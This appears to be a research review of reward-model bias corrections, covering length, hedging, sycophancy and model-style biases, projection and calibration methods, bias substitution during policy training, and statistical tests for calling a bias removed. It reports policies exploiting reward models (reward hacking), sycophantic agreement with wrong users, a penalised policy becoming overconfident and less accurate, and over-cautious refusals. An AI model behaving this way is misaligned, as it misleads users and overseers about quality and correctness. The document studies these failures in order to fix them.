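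Their probe contrasts answers that agree with the user's suggestion with answers that don't. The table gives unweighted averages over four datasets, in per cent. The "wrong user" columns cover questions the reward model got right on its own, and the "right user" columns cover those it got wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees with wrong user: before | after | Agrees with right user: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
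| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

On average across the models, agreement with users fell by about 6 points when the users were wrong and by about 24 points when they were right. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

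Any successful correction would cause part of the loss. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to the answer it would prefer without the user's opinion and 3 points to the answer the user favors. When the user is wrong and the model's own preference is right, the 3 points make the wrong answer score higher, and removing them fixes the mistake. But when the user is right and the model's preference is wrong, those points correct the model's mistake, so removing them brings it back. A reward model that ignores the user's opinion can't use it to correct its own errors, which is a drawback only if developers want it to do so.

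If agreement added a fixed bonus to the reward, removing that bonus would end agreement with wrong users on questions that the model can answer, but this agreement mostly persisted after the projection. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics questions, it rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent, while agreement with right users fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent. Removing a fixed bonus could not do that, so either the projection removed something that helped the model recognise correct answers, or agreement doesn't add to the reward as a separate, fixed amount.

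### The style of other language models

Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability per byte it assigned to a response, relative to the median of the other nine. A high value means the response reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They correlated this value with the reward across 4,800 responses to real users' prompts.

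The correlations are weak, averaging between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value depending on the reward model, but some are larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

This is evidence only for the correlation claim. A capable language model may assign higher probability to good answers than a weak one does, in which case a reward model that scored only quality would produce the same pattern. Fein and colleagues showed that the correlations persist under other choices of panel and normalisation, but those checks don't hold content fixed. A first step would be to have one language model restate another's answers, with a second rewrite to offset the polish that rewriting adds. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether the reward model has a style bias to remove.

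### Does one direction hold the bias?

Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which a linear correction can reduce, and sycophancy and model style as high-complexity biases. To support this division, they used iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced. This method trains a linear classifier to detect a property, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left until none can detect the property.

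Ravfogel and colleagues needed many rounds of projection because several directions can each carry part of a property. Removing gender from word vectors over 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85 per cent accuracy. They also removed the writer's dialect from a classifier that judged the sentiment of tweets, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated. With no association, removing dialect lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets came from one dialect group, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent, although some of the original 84 must have come from guessing sentiment by dialect.

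Fein and colleagues ran one round on each reward model's last hidden state. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier separates | AUC before | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
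| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The right-hand column gives little support to the division. Removing one direction nearly eliminates model style, but it removes length less completely in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the AUC stayed at 0.77.

Counting directions this way also has a mathematical problem. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a label if and only if all its groups have the same average. With two groups, removing the difference between their averages is always enough, at least on the data used to calculate it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hides gender about as well as 35 iterative rounds and changes the word vectors less. In this sense, a single direction would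 also be enough for sycophancy. A second classifier's success may only mean that the first one's direction differed from the difference between the averages.

The left-hand column is more informative about sycophancy, but it answers another question. For length, the classifier separates answers that have the feature from answers that don't. For sycophancy, it separates agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. An AUC near 0.5 there means that the last hidden state holds little linear information about which kind of agreement it is. (The classifier pools different questions, so it could miss a difference that shows up between two answers to the same question.)

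That would explain the projection's failure better than the number of directions would. Every linear correction at the last layer amounts to choosing new weights w′. If no w′ separates justified from unjustified agreement, no such correction can reward one and penalise the other.

### Resistant to a linear fix, or impossible to remove?

The information may exist elsewhere in the network. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for it in language models rather than reward models, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models knew. They calculated one difference-of-means direction for agreeing with a false claim and another for agreeing with a true one. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, and a probe could tell the two behaviours apart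 almost perfectly. From about layer 30, the directions became somewhat more similar again.

They also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with false claims more often and left its agreement with true claims largely unchanged. Subtracting the direction for true agreement did the reverse. The pattern held in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the base of two of Fein and colleagues' reward models. Preference training may have changed the pattern in those reward models, and real conversations contain harder claims than simple arithmetic such as 18 − 12 = 5. But the result makes it plausible that a correction in the middle layers could succeed where one at the last layer failed. Its effects would be harder to predict, because the later layers are nonlinear and can use information that no linear probe detects,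 such as the information about gender that Ravfogel and colleagues' small network recovered.

A linear correction has also worked on another form of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, studied feedback on poems that the user claims to like or dislike. They trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score S from the reward:

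R̂ = R − λS.

This has the same form as the projection, except that they chose λ themselves, so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. They then selected the best of up to 32 answers for each of 300 poems. Choosing from more answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the corrected one. They didn't measure whether the selected feedback was otherwise as good.

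Poems are an easier case for a uniform penalty than factual claims. A user's liking for a poem is little reason to praise it more, so the user's opinion should have almost no effect, whether it is favorable or unfavorable. A correction for factual claims has to depend on whether the claim is true, and a uniform penalty doesn't. Fein and colleagues' result therefore rules out one probe, applied at one layer, as a remedy for factual sycophancy in these five models. A stronger test would build separate probes for agreement with true claims and with false claims in a reward model's middle layers, project out only the false-claim probe, and measure both rates of agreement again.

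## Does the bias stay away once a policy is trained on the corrected reward?

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality, length and confidence, though only quality should count. The model scores two new answers to the same question. Answer A is correct and long and expresses no confidence, while answer B is wrong, short and very confident.

| | Quality | Length | Confidence | Original score | Score without length |
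|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The original reward model scores A at 5 and B at 4. After a developer removes the length bias completely, the corrected model scores A at 2 and B at 3. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but A's extra length no longer outweighs B's extra confidence.

A test on fixed responses can easily miss this. If the test answers are all equally confident, the corrected score ranks them by quality alone and the correction looks perfect. But a policy in training also produces confident answers, and the reward makes them more common. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1. The best policy produces A 73 per cent of the time under the original score and 27 per cent of the time under the corrected score. Average quality falls from 1.46 to 0.54.

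The same correction helps with other answers. If the right answer had a length of 1, and the wrong one had a length of 3 and a confidence of only 1, the wrong answer would win 4 to 3 before the correction and lose 2 to 1 after it.

Lamparth and colleagues call this mismatch between the audit distribution and the policy's own responses a "measurement-versus-optimization gap".

### Six outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected reward, using the same reference policy and the same β for both. They check whether the average true reward, meaning the quality the developer wants, went up or down, and whether the average amount of any other spurious feature changed. They call a feature spurious if, on the audit distribution, it adds no information about the true reward once you know the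 prompt and the other features.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for a clean one, because the policy really does get better.

The right-hand column is broader than its labels suggest because it includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would fall there too. It is narrower in that it excludes changes in features that are partly informative about quality. If length is partly informative about completeness, for example, a shift towards longer answers doesn't count as substitution.

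The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution, meaning the distribution of responses used to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curves upwards with length, so its slope depends on where one measures it. On responses of average length, the slope was 1, and subtracting it led to harmful substitution. On responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated slope was −1.4, so the "correction" added reward for length. The true reward then went up because longer responses in this simulation also tended to be better.

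### Why a fixed test cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to the audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the test can use the original reward, the corrected reward, all the features and the true reward, which no real benchmark has, for every response in the audit set. Accuracy on RewardBench, style-controlled accuracy on RM-Bench and correlations between length and reward are all tests of this kind.

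The proof uses the same score as the example above, quality plus length plus confidence. Each feature follows a bell curve, and the three are uncorrelated in the audit set. The correction subtracts length. Lamparth and colleagues then describe four situations with the same reward model, correction and audit set, so every test on the audit set gives the same result in all four. The situations differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in the reference policy's responses.

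For bell curves and a reward that adds up features, the best policy has a simple form. Rewarding length raises the average of every feature that is correlated with length, by an amount equal to the covariance divided by β. Subtracting length from the reward undoes those shifts:

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β,

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β.

With β = 1 and all variances equal to 1, the four reference policies give these results. (The proof allows any small positive number where the third row has 0.25.)

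| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the third row, which is not what we would expect from a policy that has swapped one bias for another. The proof still holds, because changing that row's first correlation to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 while quality still falls by 0.25 and the audit set stays the same.

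The proof assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses, which Lamparth and colleagues ensure by cutting off the tails of the bell curves. It also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. They admit that this last assumption is hard to satisfy in real text, since a very short response has little room for exclamation marks.

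The proof also needs an audit set that differs from the reference policy's own responses. If the developer instead samples the audit set from the reference policy and knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy would do under either reward, without training it, by weighting each response by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

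This existence proof shows that four such situations are possible, but not that they are common, and fixed tests can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's performance, as judged by the other reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Those accuracies would help a developer choose between reward models, but the developer couldn't rely on them to show that a particular correction had worked.

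A companion theorem shows that a test can always identify the outcome if it can also use the responses of both trained policies, the true reward and a list of the spurious features. The theorem does little more than restate the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in averages that can be calculated from those responses. Its conditions are hard to meet in practice, since nobody has a complete list of spurious features or a perfect measure of quality.

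Tests that look only at rankings also don't detect changes in the scale of the reward, although halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling β. Subtracting a feature can even widen the spread of the rewards. Suppose the reward puts a weight of 0.5 on length and 1 each on confidence and quality, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Length then partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41. The policy would then move further from the reference policy, even with β unchanged.

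### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, minus a penalty for length:

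corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

They ran training four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, then asked every policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For the TriviaQA questions, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
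| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended. The policy also became more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong, while its MMLU accuracy held steady. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. The runs with λ = 0 show no such damage, so the penalty must have caused it, not reinforcement learning in general.

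Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution of confidence for length. They attribute it to reward models giving hedged answers lower scores, and to the length penalty also discouraging hedges because they take up words. This is plausible, given the strong bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Lamparth and colleagues say they did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers among those the policy wrote.

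Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from the drop in accuracy. The policy therefore did more than learn to sound surer, which would have left accuracy unchanged. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

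Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers cut off every answer at 256 tokens during training. A penalty of λ = 4 brought the length back to about where it started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or close to the margin of error. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which pushed answers 22 tokens below their original length. So the experiment shows that an excessive length penalty can cause harm that the usual checks miss, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty of the right size does so.

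Whether confidence is spurious here is also debatable. Before the penalty, the policy's stated confidence predicted fairly well whether its answers were correct (AUC 0.72). If that holds among different answers to the same question, confidence carries information about the true reward, and under the paper's definitions the result would count as overcorrection, though the policy got worse either way.

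Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although a penalty on length could plausibly have raised or lowered it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), who found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy ended up with more of both. If that pattern is more typical, reducing verbosity might also reduce sycophancy.

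An earlier experiment is consistent with the GRPO runs. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty while training three other language models with a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-4's preference for the penalised policies still declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare the number of refusals with an unpenalised policy's, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

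### Two published corrections, tested again

Because a penalty with a hand-picked strength is a crude correction, Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published methods that estimate the length bias from data. These were Fein and colleagues' null-space projection and the regression calibration introduced in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Lamparth and colleagues applied both to the same five reward models and used each corrected model to pick the best of 64 answers.

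The projection results match those Fein and colleagues published. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The calibration results vary more. In the table, the correlation is between length and reward among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and the win rate compares the selected answers with the uncorrected model's choices.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Maths accuracy before (%) | Maths accuracy after (%) |
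|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 66.2 |

The calibration had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation, but within prompts it made three models that had preferred long answers prefer short ones, and it strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing preference for short answers. On the maths problems it did the opposite, and all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. This is likely because a trend fitted to all the prompts together is affected by differences between them. Hard maths problems probably have longer solutions and lower rewards, so the trend slopes downwards, and subtracting it adds reward for length.

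Lamparth and colleagues present this as an example of the gap between measurement and optimisation. The example is mild because the same language model produced the candidate answers for both fitting and selection. The developer's mistake would be to look at the wrong statistic. Calculating the correlation within prompts, on a fixed set of answers, would have revealed the problem before any selection or training.

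The effects on the selected answers are also small. All the win rates lie within 2 points of 50 per cent, and the largest loss is 3.6 points of maths accuracy. Huang and colleagues had reported much better results from actual training. Policies trained on their calibrated rewards gained between 7 and 9.5 points of length-controlled win rate over policies trained on the uncorrected ones. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since the reward models and the way of using them differ, but success in one case is little evidence of success in another.

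### What earlier policy experiments measured

Researchers were training policies on corrected rewards well before anyone had a name for bias substitution. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. Its reward model has two heads on top of the same network, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of their outputs to the preference data in the usual way, and adds the loss

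|corr(quality output, length)| − corr(length output, length).

Training the reward model pushes its length head to follow length as closely as possible and its quality head to be uncorrelated with length. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

The researchers already knew that a correction can go out of date during training. They note that the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy's responses change, so a penalty calculated from it would have to change too. They also saw that comparing two policies at a single point is misleading if one writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers higher, so they trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's score against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length.

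By this measure, policies trained on ODIN's quality head beat those trained on an ordinary reward model, with both reinforcement learning algorithms tested. A tuned length penalty also helped, but less. This is better evidence than a benchmark score for the reward model, because it comes from what the policies wrote. But *ODIN* uses length as its indicator of reward hacking, so a policy that had become more confident or more sycophantic could have looked like an improvement, particularly to a judge that also favors those traits.

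Lamparth and colleagues describe later, less successful attempts to reproduce the benefit. Bu and colleagues found that an ODIN policy won 28 per cent of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31 per cent, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2 per cent for ODIN and 19.0 per cent for the uncorrected policy. Their ODIN policy did worse than the model it was trained from, so that run may have failed.

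Other corrections have had mixed results. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained after rebalancing the data by length won 25 per cent of comparisons and lost 45, and its answers shrank to 125 tokens from the starting model's 198. Their own method, which adjusts the weight given to length according to the prompt, produced a policy that won 37 per cent and lost 28. Liu and colleagues' wrong-prompt pairs raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent, and its answers became shorter.

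Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that propose or test such corrections, including those above. In five, the policy or the selected answers got worse in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the re-tests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. Nobody had isolated the correction's effect on policy quality in the remaining thirteen. None of the 30 reported the evidence needed to certify success, and none measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers.

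That finding concerns what researchers reported and doesn't mean the corrections failed. The required evidence is hard to produce, and a few of the works came fairly close. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, for example, tracked how often its corrected reward model led to refusals of harmless requests. The rate was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected model, a small increase that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Even a study that met the full standard could rule out substitution only among the features it measured. It would also miss changes that leave a feature's average the same, as when half of the answers become overconfident and the other half timid.

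### Do corrections remove an association or an effect?

Lamparth and colleagues give a further reason for distrust, which is that current corrections are "associational". Their standard example regresses the reward on a set of features over the audit distribution and subtracts the fitted contribution of length:

corrected reward = r − g · length,

where g is the regression coefficient. Like any regression coefficient, g can include the effects of omitted properties, so the subtraction doesn't isolate what length does. Lamparth and colleagues extend this criticism to linear probes, including the projection of Fein and colleagues and the penalty of Papadatos and Freedman.

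One can reply that a projection is an intervention in the ordinary sense, not a regression. Fein and colleagues call their method "model-internal" because it changes the network's activations and then recomputes the score. The difference between the old and new scores is exactly what the removed direction contributed to the reward, and no confounder can distort it.

The reply is right about the direction but doesn't establish what the direction represents, which depends on the examples used to build the probe. The hedging probe used answers in which only the opening was changed, so the average difference in activations is the average causal effect of the opening, and this correction is not associational. The criticism does apply to the length probe for AlpacaEval, which was built from answers not matched for content. Lamparth and colleagues retested this length probe.

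The two sides are also discussing different rewards. Lamparth and colleagues say a causal correction would need the direct effect of length on the true reward. Preference data can't reveal that effect without strong assumptions, and no operation on the network can measure it. Fein and colleagues intervene on the learned reward, which anyone with the model can measure by scoring edited text. A developer needs to know how length affects the learned reward to tell what a correction removes, and needs some knowledge of how it affects the true reward to decide whether to remove it.

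Better causal evidence would make corrections more precise, but it would not prevent substitution. In both the example of A and B and the proof about audit sets, length adds directly to the score, with no confounder, and the correction subtracts exactly that amount. The policy can still get worse because it exploits whatever else the reward model overvalues.

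## Which tests should come before a bias is called removable?

Nobody has published an agreed set of tests for calling a reward model's bias removable, so the series below combines checks from reward-model research, epidemiology and drug trials.

| Test | Intervention | Control | Result that refutes the claim | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | Several editors change only the feature | The same editors rewrite without changing it | No shift, or an equal shift in the control | The feature moves the score on these prompts |
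| 2. Standard | Compare the shift with a standard chosen beforehand | Pairs on which the right verdict is obvious | The standard calls for the shift | The effect is a bias by that standard |
| 3. Ablation | Hold the component fixed | Ablate random components of equal size | Random ablations shrink the shift as much | The effect depends on the component |
| 4. Insertion | Copy the component's activity into a run without the feature | Copy activity from a rewrite that lacks the feature | No shift appears | The component can produce the effect |
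| 5. Content | Rank answers of known quality with the corrected reward | The original reward and a deliberately damaged one | Accuracy clearly falls by more than a fixed margin | The correction spared the content that the test covers |
| 6. Repetition | Measure again with new rewrites, new prompts and a fresh probe | A planted bias that the measurement should find | The remaining effect clearly exceeds a fixed margin | The effect is negligible on prompts of this kind |
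| 7. Policy | Optimise from at least two reference policies | Policies optimised on the original reward | Quality does not rise, or an off-target feature drifts | These policies improve without substitution among the measured features |

### Sham rewrites

Suppose restating the same facts in twice as many words raises a reward model's score by 0.50 points on average. Part of that increase could come from the editor improving the wording in other ways. Researchers can measure that part with a sham rewrite, in which the same editor gets the same instructions except that the answer must keep its original length. If the sham raises the score by 0.02 points, lengthening explains nearly all of the 0.50, but if the sham raises it by 0.40, lengthening explains little.

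*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a brain-stimulation experiment with a similar design. Some participants received a current, some wore electrodes without a current, and some received nothing. The researchers expected no change in the group that received nothing, but some of its members' accuracy changed, which casts doubt on any change in accuracy after real stimulation. Hunter and colleagues also note that a placebo often has an effect. A developer should therefore compare lengthening with the sham, and not assume that the sham does nothing.

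In epidemiology, a negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the control must have no causal link to the outcome but must share the biases of the real comparison. A script that deletes one comma is a poor control for an editor that polishes the text, because the script does no polishing. Even a good control can mislead. *Negative controls*, another paper on the method, points out that a result near zero may hide biases that cancel. For example, an editor might raise the score by 0.3 points by fixing the spelling and lower it by 0.3 by making a vivid phrase dull.

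Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the spread of systematic error from dozens of negative controls, which here could be sham edits such as swapping synonyms or reordering clauses. Suppose 40 sham edits shift the reward by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A length effect of 0.50 is three standard deviations above that average, but an effect of 0.20 is only one. With enough pairs, an ordinary test would find the 0.20 effect highly significant, even though meaningless edits often shift the reward as much. The method assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that lengthening a response introduces errors like those from the sham edits.

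A test that edits answers to add a feature must also check that the edits added it. Wang and colleagues checked this in their search for unnamed biases. In TikTok brainstorming, 77.3 per cent of the edited answers had long bullets, but so did 29.7 per cent of the originals. The edit raised the feature's frequency by only 48 percentage points, so the measured effect may be about half of what a complete edit would give. Each of the other 16 features was present in at least 91 per cent of the edited answers.

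Even when a shift survives these checks, the developer needs to compare it with a standard before calling it a bias. In the same study, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward significantly, but the judge did not significantly disfavor it, so the effect does not count as a bias by that standard. Testing the judge on pairs with an obvious right answer, such as a correct date against a wrong one, would show whether it can tell good answers from bad.

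### Random components of equal size

Any ablation disturbs the network, so the third test needs to compare the chosen neurons with random sets, which Shinoda and colleagues' study did not do. Each random set should have the same number of neurons in the same layers, and ablating it should change the activity by a similar amount. If ablating the chosen set shrinks the length effect more than ablating any of 99 random sets, chance alone would produce that result 1 per cent of the time.

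A random direction is a weak control for testing whether a bias can be removed. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the reward weights w is typically about 1/64, so projecting it out barely changes any score. A better control is a direction fitted to the same activations with meaningless labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its success on real tags is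 much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have relied on the property of interest.

The choice of control task matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task gives a word such as "love" one fixed tag, while in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's tag, which is unlike any natural task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control closer to the real problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control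 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position still helps but nothing else does. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

Researchers can build a similar control for a length probe by swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs of long and short answers, chosen at random, and fitting the probe again. The average difference in length roughly cancels, but the new direction still comes from the same activations and procedure. Projecting out many such directions, one at a time, shows how much the length effect shrinks when the direction has little to do with length.

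The developer should also measure an effect that ablation ought to preserve, such as the increase in reward from correcting a wrong date. If ablation halves both this increase and the effect of length, it has probably just compressed the scores.

Insertion tests need controls too. Copying the component's activity from the long answer into the reward model's run on the short answer should raise the score, while copying it from a sham rewrite should not. If insertion fails, a successful ablation still counts as evidence, because a component can be necessary without being sufficient.

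### How much accuracy may a correction cost?

An experiment can show that any loss from a correction is smaller than an amount fixed in advance, called the non-inferiority margin, but it cannot show that the loss is exactly zero. Drug regulators use such margins to compare a new drug with an established one. Under the US FDA's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the new drug passes if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for how much less effective it is than the established one is below the margin.

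A correction can pass this test and still make the reward model less accurate. Suppose accuracy falls by 2 points, with an interval from 1 to 3. The loss is real, but it is within the 5-point margin that Fein and colleagues used on RewardBench 2. The FDA distinguishes the largest defensible margin, the established drug's whole effect, from a smaller one that preserves enough of the drug's benefit. By the same reasoning, if a developer's new reward model is 3 points more accurate than the old one, a correction could erase the entire improvement and still pass with a 5-point margin.

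Average accuracy can also hide a large loss on a small share of prompts. If length is relevant to one prompt in ten and the correction lowers accuracy on those prompts by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. The cases where the longer answer is better therefore need their own margin for acceptable loss, and enough examples to test it.

If the correction fails, the developer can retry it at partial strength. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, which rescaling can fix, or it may remove a part of the feature that carries real information about quality, which rescaling generally cannot.

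A corrected reward model's pass on a benchmark means little if the benchmark could not have detected damage from the correction. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a difference its assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a lack of sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are. The agency considers the scientifically best design to be a three-group trial of the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. For a reward model, the placebo's counterpart could be a version deliberately overcorrected to penalise every extra word. If the benchmark cannot distinguish that version from the original, a pass does not show that the real correction is harmless.

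### When is the remaining effect small enough?

Suppose the correction reduces the effect of length from 0.50 points to 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.20. The remaining effect is not significantly different from zero, but the data are also compatible with an effect of 0.20, which is 40 per cent of the original bias. It would be a mistake to call the bias removed because the result is non-significant, and this mistake is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of those that concluded there was no effect based this on a non-significant result.

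An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The developer first fixes a margin Δ, then runs two one-sided tests. If M is the remaining effect and SE its standard error, a large sample passes at the 5 per cent level when

(M + Δ) / SE ≥ 1.645 and (M − Δ) / SE ≤ −1.645.

With Δ = 0.10, the values here are 1.96 and −0.65. The data rule out an effect below −0.10, but they don't rule out one above 0.10, so the correction fails. Lakens distinguishes four possible results, which for this margin could look like this:

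| Remaining effect | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Negligible |
| 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Real but negligible |
| 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.20 | Undetermined |
| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | The bias remains |

The two one-sided tests are equivalent to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies wholly inside the margins. EMA's draft uses the 95 per cent interval, which halves the risk of a false pass. The example fails either way, since its 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.18. Wang and colleagues' estimate for list formatting on mixed prompts, 0.02 points give or take 0.14, would also fail. It is close to zero, but too uncertain to show that the effect is within 0.10 of zero.

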